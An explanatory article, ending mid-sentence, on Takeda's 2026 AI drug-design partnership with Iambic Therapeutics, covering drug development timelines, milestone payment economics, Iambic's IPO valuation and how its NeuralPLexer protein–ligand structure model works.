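# Takeda's AI drug discovery partnership with Iambic Therapeutics

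## How small-molecule drugs are found and how discovery partnerships pay

On 9 February 2026, Takeda and Iambic Therapeutics announced a multiyear agreement to design small-molecule drugs with artificial intelligence, starting with drugs for cancer and for gastrointestinal and inflammatory diseases. A small molecule is a drug compound small enough for chemists to make by ordinary synthesis, and patients often take it as a pill. Iambic uses its AI models and laboratory to work on a set of drug programs for Takeda, which could pay more than $1.7 billion in payments that depend on how those programs turn out. The value of these possible payments depends a good deal on how long drugs take to develop and which part of that time a design partner can shorten.

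### The two companies

Takeda is a drugmaker founded in 1781, with headquarters in Tokyo, a hub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and about 50,000 employees. Julie Kim recently succeeded Christophe Weber as chief executive. According to Takeda's *2026 Annual Integrated Report* (2026), revenue in the year to March 2026 was $28.3 billion, with 31 percent from gastroenterology and 13 percent from oncology. The work with Iambic begins in roughly these two fields. It is one of more than 130 research partnerships that Takeda counts.

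Iambic, based in San Diego, is far smaller than Takeda. Tom Miller of the California Institute of Technology and Fred Manby of the University of Bristol founded it under the name Entos. It began by selling machine-learning software to drug and chemical companies. In 2021 it raised $53 million to open its own laboratory and hire medicinal chemists, because the founders had concluded that their technology was worth more for discovering drugs in-house. It renamed itself Iambic in 2023. Wu (2026), in *Iambic, an AI drug discovery specialist, banks $150M in an IPO*, puts its private funding at $462 million. The company raised another $150 million in October 2026 by listing its shares on Nasdaq. Together, these sums are a little over 2 percent of one year's revenue at Takeda.

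Iambic's own documents give two founding years, and 2019 is the better one. The announcement of the Takeda deal from Iambic (2026) gives 2020, while a press release from Iambic (2021), then called Entos, gives 2019. The University of Bristol's *Entos, Inc. announces a $53m funding raise to develop its AI-driven platform* (2021) says that the founders set up the company in 2019 and that seed money let it start operating in earnest in spring 2020.

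### From target to approval

Work on a hypothetical pill for a bowel disease would start with a target, the protein the drug should act on. Biologists choose the target based on genetic or biochemical evidence linking it to the disease. They must then validate it by confirming that the protein is involved in the disease and that changing its activity would help.

Next, chemists look for a hit, a molecule that binds to the target at all. They can use automated tests to screen a library of existing compounds against the protein, start from very small chemical fragments, or screen candidates on a computer. There are too many possible molecules to test them all. The review *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design* cites an estimate of between 10^20 and 10^24 drug-like molecules with up to 30 atoms, so a screen of one million compounds covers at most one in a hundred trillion of them.

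According to *Past, Present, and Future Perspectives on Computer-Aided Drug Design Methodologies*, hits usually act at micromolar concentrations (millionths of a mole per litre) and tend to bind proteins other than the target. Chemists modify a hit until it becomes a lead, which is reasonably selective and typically acts at nanomolar concentrations, about a thousand times lower. During lead optimization, they fix the molecule's remaining problems until the team settles on a single candidate.

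The candidate goes into preclinical testing, where animal studies establish its toxicity and a sensible dose. The company then files an investigational new drug application, or IND, which must clear before human trials can begin in the United States. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dose, Phase 2 trials test whether the drug helps patients, and Phase 3 trials test whether the benefit holds up in larger groups. In *Drug Development*, a study for the US health department, Sertkaya and Berger (2024) found that trials averaged 51 participants in Phase 1, 235 in Phase 2 and 630 in Phase 3. If the results are good enough, the company submits them to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval.

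Estimates of how long this takes vary. The most detailed breakdown of the early steps is a 2010 model by Paul and colleagues, which drew on data from 13 large drug companies and internal figures from Eli Lilly. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D*, a 2020 review of this literature by Kimmitt and Vieira, converts the model's timings to months. The table shows these alongside Sertkaya and Berger's averages.

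| Stage | Paul and colleagues (months) | Sertkaya and Berger (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 12 | – |
| Hit to lead | 18 | – |
| Lead optimization | 24 | – |
| Preclinical testing | 12 | – |
| All work before human trials | 66 | 31.2 |
| Phase 1 | 18 | 27.8 |
| Phase 2 | 30 | 34.0 |
| Phase 3 | 30 | 38.0 |
| Submission to launch, or FDA review | 18 | 16.2 |

The estimates for the period before human trials are closer than they look, because they start at different points. Sertkaya and Berger count 31.2 months from when chemists first synthesize the compound, after much of the search is over. Paul and colleagues' last two preclinical steps, lead optimization and animal testing, add up to 36 months, which is fairly close. There is little independent evidence to check either number against. Kimmitt and Vieira list the shortage of early-stage estimates as a gap in the research, and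 the 31.2 months may well be the same measurement as a figure DiMasi and colleagues published in 2016, since the two match to the decimal.

The evidence is better for the years in human trials. Phases overlap, so adding up their lengths overstates the total. Sertkaya and Berger estimate that a company starts Phase 2, on average, only 16.6 months after it starts Phase 1. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, instead used FDA review documents to measure the whole span from the start of human testing to approval. For 405 drugs that the agency approved between 2010 and 2020, the median was 8.3 years, which leaves out drugs that failed. The fastest was osimertinib, a small molecule for lung cancer, at 984 days, and some drugs took more than 20 years.

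The steps Paul and colleagues describe take 13.5 years in total, including five and a half before the first human dose. At that pace, a program that started with only a target on the day of the Takeda announcement would enter trials in August 2031 and reach the market in August 2039, though Takeda may well have handed over programs that were further along. Even an AI partner that halved the time before trials would save less than three of the 13.5 years, unless its molecules also did better in patients.

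Work before human trials accounts for more of a drug's cost than direct spending suggests. Sertkaya and Berger put the direct cost of developing one new drug at $172.7 million, including studies after approval, with only 7 percent of that spent before human trials. When they include failed compounds and the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime, the total rises to $879.3 million and the share before trials to 40 percent. The 40 percent figure is uncertain because nobody publishes preclinical spending per compound. Instead, they assumed 44.6 cents of preclinical cost for every dollar of clinical cost, a ratio from DiMasi and colleagues, who relied on data volunteered by anonymous companies and on proprietary databases.

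### What one molecule has to do at once

Chemists spend most of their effort between hit and candidate reconciling conflicting requirements. The review *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* lists binding affinity, selectivity, solubility and ADMET properties (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity).

Binding affinity is how tightly the molecule, or ligand, holds on to its target. Chemists often express it as a dissociation constant, Kd, the concentration of free ligand at which half of the target molecules have a ligand attached. A smaller Kd means tighter binding. At any free concentration C, for simple one-to-one binding, the occupied share of the target is

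C / (C + Kd).

Suppose the imaginary pill produces a free concentration of 100 nanomolar around its target. A hit with a Kd of 1,000 nanomolar would occupy 9 percent of the target, probably too little to treat a disease. An optimized compound with a Kd of 10 nanomolar would occupy 91 percent at the same concentration.

The same formula applies to selectivity, which depends on how strongly the compound binds unintended proteins compared with its target. If the optimized compound binds a related protein with a Kd of 1,000 nanomolar, it occupies 9 percent of that protein and may do little harm. If the Kd is 100 nanomolar, it occupies half, and side effects become much more likely. Raising the dose increases binding to the unintended proteins as well as to the target.

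A compound also has to reach its target. If taken as a pill, it must dissolve in the gut, cross the gut wall and survive the liver, whose enzymes break down foreign molecules. It must then stay in the body long enough to work without building up to a harmful level. Fixing one problem often creates another. For example, adding a greasy chemical group can tighten binding by filling a hollow in the protein, but it also tends to make the molecule less soluble and easier for liver enzymes to break down.

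A three-dimensional structure of the protein–ligand complex, meaning the protein with the ligand bound to it, helps here because it gives the positions of the atoms in both. A chemist can see which parts of the molecule bind the protein and are best left alone. Parts that point outward into water are the natural place for a change that improves solubility. An empty corner of the pocket suggests where an extra atom might tighten the fit, and a comparison with the related protein may reveal a difference that could make the molecule more selective. Laboratories traditionally obtain such structures by experiment, often by growing crystals of the complex and scattering X-rays off them, which can be slow and sometimes fails. Iambic's NeuralPLexer model, to which Takeda gains access under the agreement, predicts the structures instead. Even with a perfect structure, a chemist still has to find out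 how tightly the ligand binds and what the liver will do to it.

So chemists work in rounds, called design-make-test-analyze cycles. In each round they design a batch of compounds, synthesize them, test them in the laboratory and use the results to plan the next batch. If liver enzymes keep destroying the imaginary pill at one spot, the next batch might contain a dozen versions with that spot blocked in different ways. Tests would show which versions last longer and whether any still bind. The whole effort takes roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the time per round. Iambic offers Takeda better predictions, which can reduce the number of rounds because fewer batches go to waste, and an automated wet lab (a laboratory for physical experiments in chemistry and biology), which can shorten each round.

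### Who pays when, and who carries the risk

Suppose a large drugmaker owns the imaginary program and hires a smaller company to design the molecule. Contracts usually use a few standard forms of payment, and each divides the risk of failure differently between the two companies.

The drugmaker owes an upfront payment when the deal is signed, and it carries all the risk on that money. The design company normally keeps the payment even if the program fails after six months.

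Research funding covers the cost of the work as it proceeds, including chemists' salaries, materials and tests. Here too the drugmaker pays for experiments that lead nowhere. The design company gets its costs back but may earn little profit, and its staff have less time to work on its own drugs. If the contract caps the budget, the design company may also have to pay for overruns.

A technology-access fee works more like a software licence. The drugmaker pays the design company to use a tool, often on projects outside the joint programs, and owes the fee even if no drug succeeds. The drugmaker also takes the risk that the tool is less useful than it hoped.

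Milestone payments shift most of the risk to the design company, because the drugmaker owes them only if a program reaches a stated event, such as the choice of a candidate, the first patient in a trial, an approval or a certain level of sales. The design company loses this income if the science fails, and it can also lose it for other reasons, because the drugmaker can usually drop a program for reasons of its own. This happens fairly often. Harrison, as summarized by Kimmitt and Vieira, attributed 15 percent of Phase 2 and Phase 3 failures between 2013 and 2015 to strategy and another 6 percent to commercial considerations. The drugmaker still bears some risk during these years, since it commonly pays for the trials, which account for most of the direct spending.

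Milestone payments also come late. Sertkaya and Berger use 11 percent a year, after inflation, as the return that money tied up in drug development could earn elsewhere. At that rate, a $100 million payment due in 13.5 years is worth about $24 million today, even if it is certain to be paid, and inflation would reduce its value further.

Royalties are a percentage of net sales and are the last payments to arrive. The design company receives them only after clinical trials and regulatory review, and the amount depends on how well the drugmaker sells the product and what competitors have launched by then. Royalties are the easiest payments for the drugmaker to promise, because it pays them only out of revenue it has already earned.

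Companies tend to announce a deal with its headline value, the most it could pay if every program met every milestone. This figure usually excludes royalties because future sales are unknown. A large headline value costs the drugmaker nothing at signing. Takeda's agreement with Iambic includes every form of payment described here, and the $1.7 billion in its announcement refers only to the success-based part.

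## The February 2026 agreement and what Iambic has done since

Under the agreement, Iambic will design drugs for Takeda, and Takeda's scientists will get to use one of Iambic's AI models. Iambic described both parts in a short announcement on 9 February 2026 but gave a figure for only one of the terms.

| Subject | Terms in the announcement | Details it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Several years | Exact length; each side's right to end it early |
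| Joint programs | "A select set" of small-molecule programs that Takeda considers a high priority | How many, against which targets, and how far along |
| Fields | At first, cancer and gastrointestinal and inflammatory diseases | Which fields may follow |
| Iambic's work | Use of its AI models and automated wet lab | How the companies divide the work |
| Software | Takeda gets access to NeuralPLexer | Who may use it, for what, and for how long |
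| Payments that do not depend on success | Upfront, research-cost and technology-access payments | Every amount |
| Success-based payments | Could exceed $1.7 billion | The exact maximum and the events that trigger payment |
| Royalties | A share of net sales of any resulting products | The percentage and how long it applies |

### Drug programs and software

In the joint programs, Iambic's scientists carry out the full design-make-test-analyze cycle, which includes laboratory work as well as computing. Iambic says each cycle takes a week. Besides NeuralPLexer, it has a model called Enchant, which predicts how a compound will behave in laboratory tests and in patients. Takeda presumably chooses the targets, since the programs are in its research areas. Takeda would presumably also sell any resulting drug, because Iambic is due a royalty on sales.

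The agreement also gives Takeda access to NeuralPLexer, the structure-prediction model. Iambic expects this to help Takeda "more broadly accelerate" its research, which suggests use well beyond the joint programs. For example, a Takeda chemist working on a sleep disorder drug without Iambic's involvement could probably use NeuralPLexer to predict how a new compound might fit its target. Takeda could therefore benefit from the agreement even if every joint program failed.

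It is less clear whether Iambic would earn anything extra from the sleep drug. The royalties apply to products "generated from this collaboration", and a drug that Takeda designs alone with Iambic's software may or may not count. If it does not, Iambic would receive only the technology-access payments for this use of its model, however well the drug sells.

Some news reports did not distinguish between the two parts of the agreement. Bionity's *Takeda secures AI platform from biotech startup Iambic for drug discovery* (2026) suggests in its title that Takeda obtained the whole platform. Chris Arendt, Takeda's chief scientific officer and head of research, may have encouraged this reading by welcoming access to Iambic's "proprietary computational platform". But NeuralPLexer is the only model that Iambic named for Takeda's own use. Iambic can run Enchant on compounds in the joint programs,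 but the chemist working on the sleep drug has no evident right to use it.

### The reasons each side gave

Arendt said the platform "offers the potential to de-risk candidate selection", improve the "probability of success" and move programs faster "from early project start to IND". Of these benefits, Takeda will be able to check speed first. In Paul and colleagues' model, a program takes five and a half years to get from a new target to the first human dose, so a large improvement should be visible within a few years, when Takeda can compare the joint programs with its own.

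A higher probability of success would be worth more, because most of the direct spending comes during trials, but Takeda will find it much harder to detect. Suppose one in ten drugs entering trials normally reaches the market, and Iambic's methods double that rate to one in five. If five joint programs entered trials, the chance of none reaching the market would be 59 percent at the normal rate and 33 percent at the doubled rate. All five could therefore quite possibly fail even if the methods worked very well, and a single approval could easily be luck. Takeda would need results from many more molecules, including those Iambic designs for itself and other partners.

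Tom Miller, Iambic's co-founder and chief executive, said that the agreement "further validates our industry-leading technology" and shows "the scale at which we can operate". Takeda's decision to sign is some evidence for the first claim, since a company with its own chemists and many research partners is well placed to judge such technology. The strength of that evidence depends on how much money Takeda committed regardless of results, because a drugmaker can make a small upfront payment to try out a promising technology but would want much more confidence before making a large one. Miller also had investors to persuade, as Iambic filed to go public seven months later.

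### The $1.7 billion in the headlines

Takeda owed none of the $1.7 billion when it signed the agreement. Iambic's announcement put the figure in a subheading rather than the title, and said that success-based payments "could exceed" it. In the trade press, *Iambic raises the bard in AI, pens $1.7B Takeda deal* (Osborne, 2026) and *Takeda and Iambic ink $1.7 B deal to advance AI driven design* (BioSpectrum Asia, 2026) both have the figure in their titles, where it reads like a price.

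Bionity used the phrase "worth up to $1.7 billion", which makes clear that Takeda may pay less but also presents the figure as a maximum. Iambic's wording implies a maximum above $1.7 billion, and the upfront, research-cost and technology-access payments are additional, as are any royalties. The headlines therefore greatly overstate what Takeda has to pay and somewhat understate what it would pay if everything went well.

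The total is also hard to interpret without the number of programs. Iambic could earn an average of about $340 million per program in success-based payments if there are five programs, or about $170 million if there are ten.

The headline total does not show when Iambic would be paid. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reported that the payments depend on "certain development and commercial objectives", a phrase that covers everything from early research to sales. If a tenth of the total were tied to events before human trials, such as choosing a candidate or filing an IND, Iambic could earn up to $170 million within several years. If nearly all of it depended on approvals and large annual sales, Iambic might wait until the late 2030s to receive any substantial payment.

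### The prospectus as a source on the deal

Iambic has since filed to sell shares to the public in the United States, which requires a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. It filed the first version with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 21 September 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iambic Therapeutics (IAM) files S-1 to bring AI drug discovery public* (2026). It filed an amended version with a price range for the shares on 8 October and set the final price on 14 October.

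US rules generally require Iambic to describe its most important contracts, and often to file them as exhibits. It may black out terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. The prospectus and its exhibits are therefore the best place to look for the details missing from the announcement. News coverage of the filing has concentrated on the share sale and Iambic's own drugs. pharmaphorum's *Iambic prices its IPO, seeking to raise up to $160m* (2026) and Nexithon Technologies' *Iambic's $150M IPO Tests the Promise of AI-Designed Cancer Drugs* (2026) both draw on the prospectus, but they mention Takeda only in their lists of partners.

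Some of these details, such as exclusivity, could change the agreement's value a good deal. Drugmakers often ask a design partner not to work on the same target for itself or anyone else. A promise covering a few named proteins would barely restrict Iambic, but one covering a whole family of proteins could keep it out of promising areas of cancer research, the field of its own most advanced drugs.

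Termination rights are just as important. If Takeda dropped a program, Iambic would lose the research funding and any chance of later payments from it. Iambic could develop the molecules itself or offer them to another company if the contract returned them. If Takeda kept them, Iambic would have only the money it had already received and what its scientists had learned.

The licence terms also determine how data can be used. Every compound that Iambic makes and tests for Takeda produces measurements that could help train Iambic's models. If the terms allow this, even a failed program could improve Iambic's predictions for other customers. Takeda has reason to object, since some of those customers are its competitors.

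Readers can partly check the sums against Iambic's accounts. When a design company receives an upfront payment for several years of work, it usually records the money as revenue gradually, as it does the work, so one year's revenue can understate the payment. Suppose Takeda paid $40 million upfront for a four-year project. If the work proceeded evenly, Iambic would report $10 million of revenue from that payment each year and carry the rest on its balance sheet as deferred revenue. US accounting rules also require a listed company to report how much revenue comes from any customer that provides at least a tenth of the total, although it need not name the customer.

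### AbbVie and the other partners

Iambic signed an agreement with another large drugmaker, AbbVie, in September 2026. pharmaphorum's *Iambic files IPO after signing up AbbVie as new partner* (2026) reported that Iambic announced the agreement, released a new version of Enchant and filed for its share offering within a day. The multi-year agreement covers small-molecule drugs in immunology, neuroscience and oncology. AbbVie owes an upfront payment, and Iambic can earn milestone payments and tiered royalties, whose percentage usually rises with sales.

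The companies did not disclose any amounts for the AbbVie agreement. It may still be worth more to Iambic than the Takeda agreement, despite the latter's billion-dollar headline value. For example, if AbbVie made the larger upfront payment, Iambic would gain more from the AbbVie agreement in the short run.

Iambic's agreements with Takeda and AbbVie probably overlap. Both cover cancer, and AbbVie's immunology work could include inflammatory bowel diseases, where it already competes with Takeda. Iambic must therefore keep the two companies' confidential work separate and avoid promising both the same target. It also has to divide its laboratory capacity and chemists' time between these two large customers and its own drugs. Weekly rounds of designs are useful to Takeda only if the laboratory has time to make and test the compounds.

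Iambic's other partners are Lundbeck, Revolution Medicines, Jazz Pharmaceuticals and Bayer. Nexithon Technologies calls all six relationships discovery partnerships, but they differ a lot in scope. The Lundbeck agreement of September 2024 is for a single small-molecule migraine drug, according to BioWorld. Iambic (2025) announced in October 2025 that it and Jazz are testing Iambic's cancer drug IAM1363 together with zanidatamab, an antibody from Jazz, in a group of patients with breast cancer. Their agreement does not involve designing a new drug, so the number of partners overstates how many companies have hired Iambic to design molecules.

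### The public offering

In its amended prospectus, Iambic offered 9.375 million shares at $15 to $17 each. It sold them at $16, and trading began on Nasdaq on 15 October. The banks that managed the sale had an option to buy another 1.4 million shares, which would raise about $22 million more at the same price.

Two existing shareholders, ARK Investment Management and Duquesne Family Office, had signalled that together they would buy about $60 million of the $150 million offering, according to pharmaphorum. Such signals are not usually binding. If both firms followed through, other investors had to provide only about $90 million, so the offering was a weaker test of outside demand than its size suggests.

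Iambic plans to spend $75 million of the $150 million on mid-stage trials of IAM1363, which blocks HER2, a protein that drives some breast and lung cancers. It hopes to start a trial that could support approval in 2027. It has set aside $15 million each for two newer cancer drugs, IAM217 and IAM-C1. It filed the IND for IAM217 on 5 October, according to Nexithon Technologies, and expected to file one for IAM-C1 before the end of the year. Another $20 million is for the AI platform, and the remaining $25 million presumably covers the banks' fees and general expenses.

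Iambic intends to spend 70 percent of the money it raised from selling shares ($105 million) on its own cancer drugs and 13 percent on its AI platform. The reported plans include no spending on Takeda's programs, possibly because Takeda's research-cost payments cover them.

Iambic will probably need more money. The average direct cost of developing one drug is $172.7 million, according to the cost study for the US health department. That is more than twice what Iambic has set aside for IAM1363, although the average includes research before trials and studies after approval. Payments from partners, such as Takeda's for access to NeuralPLexer, could help fund Iambic's own trials, but a milestone payment in the 2030s would come too late for the next stage of IAM1363.

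### Iambic's market value and the headline value

Estimates of Iambic's value based on the offering price differ slightly. Nexithon Technologies, an investment firm, put it near $758 million, while pharmaphorum had put it at more than $800 million a few days earlier. The two figures are probably consistent, because a value of $758 million at $16 a share implies about 47.4 million shares, which would be worth $805 million at $17, the top of the price range.

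The lower figure presumably includes the $150 million that Iambic had just raised, which would put investors' valuation of the existing business at about $608 million. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists a valuation of $671 million for April 2026, two months after the Takeda announcement, on its page *Iambic Therapeutics IPO*. The valuation would then have fallen about 9 percent by October, but the comparison is rough because the two figures may count employees' share options differently.

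The shares had risen to about $24.50 by 16 October, the second day of trading, according to *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public* (Bell, 2026). With the same number of shares, Iambic was worth about $1.16 billion at that price, 53 percent more than at the offering price. Two days of trading are a poor guide to later performance. Bell notes that shares in Exscientia, another AI drug designer, had fallen roughly 80 percent from their debut price when it agreed in 2024 to be bought by its rival Recursion. Recursion's own shares fell from $18 at its listing to just under $4.

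Even at $24.50 a share, Iambic's market value was less than the $1.7 billion that Takeda might pay it. The two figures measure different things. The market value is what investors think everything the company owns and may earn is worth today, including its cash, drugs, models and partnerships, after they subtract expected costs and allow for failure and delay. The $1.7 billion comes from a single contract and assumes that every program meets every milestone, with no reduction for the years of waiting.

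If Iambic had a one-in-ten chance of earning a $100 million milestone payment in eight years, the payment's expected value would be $10 million. Discounted at the 11 percent annual return in the health department study, that would be worth about $4.3 million today. An investor could therefore believe everything in the announcement and still add only a few million dollars to their estimate of Iambic's value for each $100 million in the headline.

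The offering price also gives a rough upper limit on what investors thought the success-based payments were worth. If they saw no value in anything else except the new cash, the remaining $608 million would equal 36 cents for each dollar of the $1.7 billion. But they must have placed considerable value on Iambic's own drugs, since most of their money was going there, so their estimate for the Takeda payments was probably far lower.

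Either figure can also change without the other. Good trial results for IAM1363 might lift the shares to about $36, which would make Iambic worth $1.7 billion without changing any payment in the Takeda contract. If Takeda dropped half of the joint programs, Iambic could lose much of its potential earnings from them, but its shares might barely move if investors had expected little from those programs.

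## NeuralPLexer: predicting how a drug molecule sits in a protein

NeuralPLexer, the model that Takeda's own scientists can use, predicts the structure of a protein–ligand complex, including the ligand's pose (its position and shape once bound). Older docking programs start from an existing structure of the protein and try to fit the ligand into it. NeuralPLexer is a co-folding model, which means it predicts both structures together.

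NeuralPLexer's main attraction is speed. Iambic says that measuring a structure by experiment takes weeks of specialized work, so most drug programs do it for only a handful of key compounds. Chemists who make a dozen new compounds a week therefore have to guess how most of them bind.

Zhuoran Qiao developed the original model at the California Institute of Technology with Iambic's co-founder Tom Miller, Animashree Anandkumar and researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia. *State-specific protein-ligand complex structure prediction with a multi-scale deep generative model* (Qiao, Nie and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. The second version, which was trained in October 2023 according to Iambic's *Transforming Computational Drug Discovery with NeuralPLexer2*, also covered complexes of several proteins, DNA and RNA. The third followed in December 2024, when *NeuralPLexer3* (Qiao, Ding and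 colleagues, 2024) reported a new method of generating structures. *NeuralPLexer3* (Qiao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference a year later, gave the same headline scores. NeuralPLexer3 seems to be the newest version Iambic has described publicly, so Takeda presumably has either that or an unpublished successor.

### Inputs and output

The user supplies the protein's amino-acid sequence and a chemical graph of the ligand, which lists the ligand's atoms and the bonds between them. Aspirin's graph has 13 atoms and 13 bonds, excluding hydrogen. The graph also records stereochemistry, which distinguishes molecules with the same atoms and bonds but different arrangements in space, such as mirror images. A protein may bind one mirror image tightly and the other hardly at all.

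NeuralPLexer can also take a template, which is an existing structure of the same protein or a close relative, either measured or predicted. The original version used templates from AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's 2021 model for predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. That version of NeuralPLexer also used the output of a protein language model, a network that has learned statistical patterns from a large set of protein sequences.

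NeuralPLexer outputs three-dimensional coordinates for every atom except hydrogen. A protein of 300 amino acids with a small ligand has roughly 2,300 such atoms, so the model produces about 7,000 numbers. It also assigns confidence scores to different parts of the structure. Each run starts from a different random arrangement of atoms and can end in a different structure, so a chemist can generate several and keep the one with the highest confidence score.

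### Measuring the error in a pose

Developers test a model on complexes that experimenters have already measured. They lay the predicted binding pocket over the measured one and then, without moving the ligand any further, compare the ligand's atoms. The usual measure is the ligand RMSD, or root-mean-square distance:

ligand RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N]

Here N is the number of ligand atoms and each d is the distance between an atom's predicted and measured positions. Distances are in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

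Take a fragment of three atoms:

| Atom | Measured position (Å) | Predicted position (Å) | Distance (Å) | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0, 2.5) | 2.92 | 8.50 |

The squared distances add up to 10.5. Dividing by three gives 3.5, and the square root is 1.87 Å. An RMSD under 2 Å usually counts as a success, so this pose passes, even though atom C is almost two bond lengths from where it should be. In a larger molecule, the RMSD can be low even when one atom is further off. If 29 atoms were each off by 1 Å and one atom by 5 Å, the RMSD would be only 1.34 Å, but that one atom might be the one a chemist was planning to change.

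A pose can also have a low RMSD but be physically impossible. Martin Buttenschoen, Garrett Morris and Charlotte Deane of the University of Oxford wrote PoseBusters, a set of automatic checks, to catch such cases. It checks, among other things, bond lengths and angles, the flatness of rings that should be flat, stereochemistry, and overlap between the ligand and the protein. The benchmark of the same name is a set of measured complexes on which developers can report both accuracy and physical validity.

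### Bound and unbound shapes

Many proteins change shape when a ligand binds. A loop may swing aside to open a pocket, or two halves of the protein may close around the ligand. AlphaFold2 does not account for the ligand, so it cannot determine which shape a chemist needs.

KRAS, a protein that drives many cancers, has a pocket that opens for certain drugs. For one such complex, AlphaFold2 predicted the closed form, in which the drug would collide with the protein. Qiao and colleagues removed the region around the pocket from that prediction and had NeuralPLexer rebuild it with the drug present, which produced an open pocket. The drug's RMSD was 2.08 Å, just above the usual 2 Å threshold, and by another measure the pocket's atoms were slightly less accurate than in AlphaFold2's version. The open pocket would still be more useful to a chemist.

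The problem is common. The same researchers collected 154 cases in which AlphaFold2 had the overall fold right but the details of the pocket wrong. They placed each ligand where experiments had found it, and only 18 percent fitted into the predicted protein without a collision. Given the location of the pocket and the rest of the protein, NeuralPLexer predicted an accurate, collision-free complex in at most 35 percent of these difficult cases, though this was clearly better than the physics-based program they compared it with.

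The protein's shape can also indicate what a drug will do. For example, some drugs hold a protein in an inactive shape, and a chemist who wants that effect needs to know which shape a new compound favours.

### How the original model works

The original model encodes the inputs, predicts which parts of the ligand and protein touch, and then generates the structure's coordinates.

In the encoding stage, a neural network converts the ligand's graph into lists of numbers that describe each atom and its relation to others. It also uses small rigid frames, each formed by neighbouring bonds, whose orientation can represent left- and right-handed arrangements. The developers trained this network beforehand on databases of molecular shapes and biological activity. The protein gets a similar description based on its sequence, the language model's output and any template.

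The next stage predicts a contact map, a table with an entry for each pairing of an amino acid with a part of the ligand. For a distance of d ångströms, the entry is

1 − d / 8,

with a floor just above zero. A pair 4 Å apart scores 0.5, and anything beyond 8 Å scores practically nothing. The network first estimates a range of likely distances for each pair and computes the map from those. It then draws one contact at random, with likelier contacts drawn more often, and takes that contact as given when it updates the rest of the map. It repeats this until every selected part of the ligand has a place. Suppose a ligand could fit in either of two pockets. An average over both possibilities might put it somewhere between them, where it cannot bind. Once the network has drawn a contact in one pocket, it can place the rest of the ligand there too.

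The final stage uses diffusion, a technique also common in image generators. During training, the developers add random noise to the coordinates of a measured structure until it is unrecognizable. The network learns to predict the clean structure from the noisy one. To generate a new structure, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps.

NeuralPLexer does not blur everything at the same rate. At time t, the fraction of an original coordinate that survives under the noise is

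e^(−λt),

where λ sets how fast it fades. The developers set λ to 6 for the alpha carbons, the atoms (one per amino acid) that trace the path of the protein chain. For all other atoms they set it to 37.5. At t = 0.05, about 74 percent of the signal remains for the alpha carbons but only 15 percent for the rest. Fine detail therefore disappears first and the overall fold last. Generation runs the other way, so the fold takes shape before the details.

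The program uses the contact map to measure each ligand atom's position from a weighted average of the alpha carbons that the ligand is predicted to touch. Even in the noisiest state, the ligand therefore begins near its predicted pocket, and the program does not have to search the whole surface of the protein.

At each step, the network predicts the finished structure from the current noisy coordinates. The program rotates this prediction to line up with the previous one, because the whole complex might otherwise spin between steps. It then moves the atoms part of the way towards the prediction and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. As the run goes on, it also increasingly favors the structures to which the model assigns the highest probability.

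The developers trained the full model on 74,477 structures deposited by early 2019 in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured protein structures. Training took 16 days on six Nvidia V100 chips, a small job even by 2022 standards.

### What the 2022 tests found

Qiao and colleagues' best-known result comes from PDBBind2020, a docking benchmark in which they gave each program the protein's measured structure but not the location of the pocket. NeuralPLexer placed 39.5 percent of ligands within 2 Å. They described this as a 78 percent improvement on DiffDock, the strongest earlier AI method, but that figure applies only when each program generates a single pose, and it implies that DiffDock placed about 22 percent. In their main results table, DiffDock placed 38.2 percent, presumably because it could generate several poses and choose among them. NeuralPLexer was therefore barely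 more accurate than DiffDock at its best, but it was much faster, taking 2.1 seconds per complex compared with 40.

The tests of bound and unbound shapes also showed modest gains. On one set of 33 proteins with known structures in both states, NeuralPLexer averaged 0.934 and AlphaFold2 0.929 on a standard score for overall similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. This score leaves little room for improvement because most of a protein stays the same when a ligand binds. A stricter score includes only contacts within the protein that differ between the two states. On the bound structures, NeuralPLexer scored 0.608 with the ligand and 0.501 without it, while AlphaFold2 scored 0.538.

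The drop from 0.608 to 0.501 is good evidence that the model uses the ligand to predict the protein's shape. The 0.608 score itself is less impressive, because the developers estimate that a random guess scores about 0.5. In 2022, NeuralPLexer could often move a prediction in the right direction but was far from reliably predicting how a protein would respond to a drug.

### NeuralPLexer3 and flow matching

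NeuralPLexer3 replaces contact prediction and diffusion with an encoder and a decoder, each with 350 million parameters. The encoder processes the inputs once. These now include up to 16,384 related protein sequences from other organisms, as well as the language model's output. These sequences help because amino acids that tend to change together across species are often close together in the folded protein. The decoder then generates the coordinates in a series of steps, using a technique called flow matching.

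Let x₀ be a random starting arrangement of the atoms and x₁ the measured structure. During training, the developers connect them by a straight path. At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the atoms are at

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁.

At t = 0.25, every atom has covered a quarter of its route. The velocity along this path is constant and equals x₁ − x₀. The network has to learn a velocity for any arrangement it may meet on the way, and the flow-matching objective is

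L(θ) = E‖u_θ(t, xₜ) − u(t, xₜ)‖².

Here u is the correct velocity, u_θ is the network's estimate, θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and E means an average over many structures, starting points and times. Training adjusts θ to make the network's estimates as close as possible, on average, to the correct velocities.

In practice, NeuralPLexer3 predicts the finished structure and derives the velocity from it. If the prediction is p, the velocity is (p − xₜ)/(1 − t), the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. The same error in p therefore causes a larger velocity error as t approaches 1. To account for this, the training procedure weights errors about 1,600 times as heavily at t = 1 as at t = 0. It also penalizes errors in distances and orientations within the structure. When aligning a predicted complex with the measured one, it gives each atom of the ligand of interest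 ten times the weight of an alpha carbon and ignores the protein's side chains.

To generate a structure, the program moves from time t to a later time s with the step

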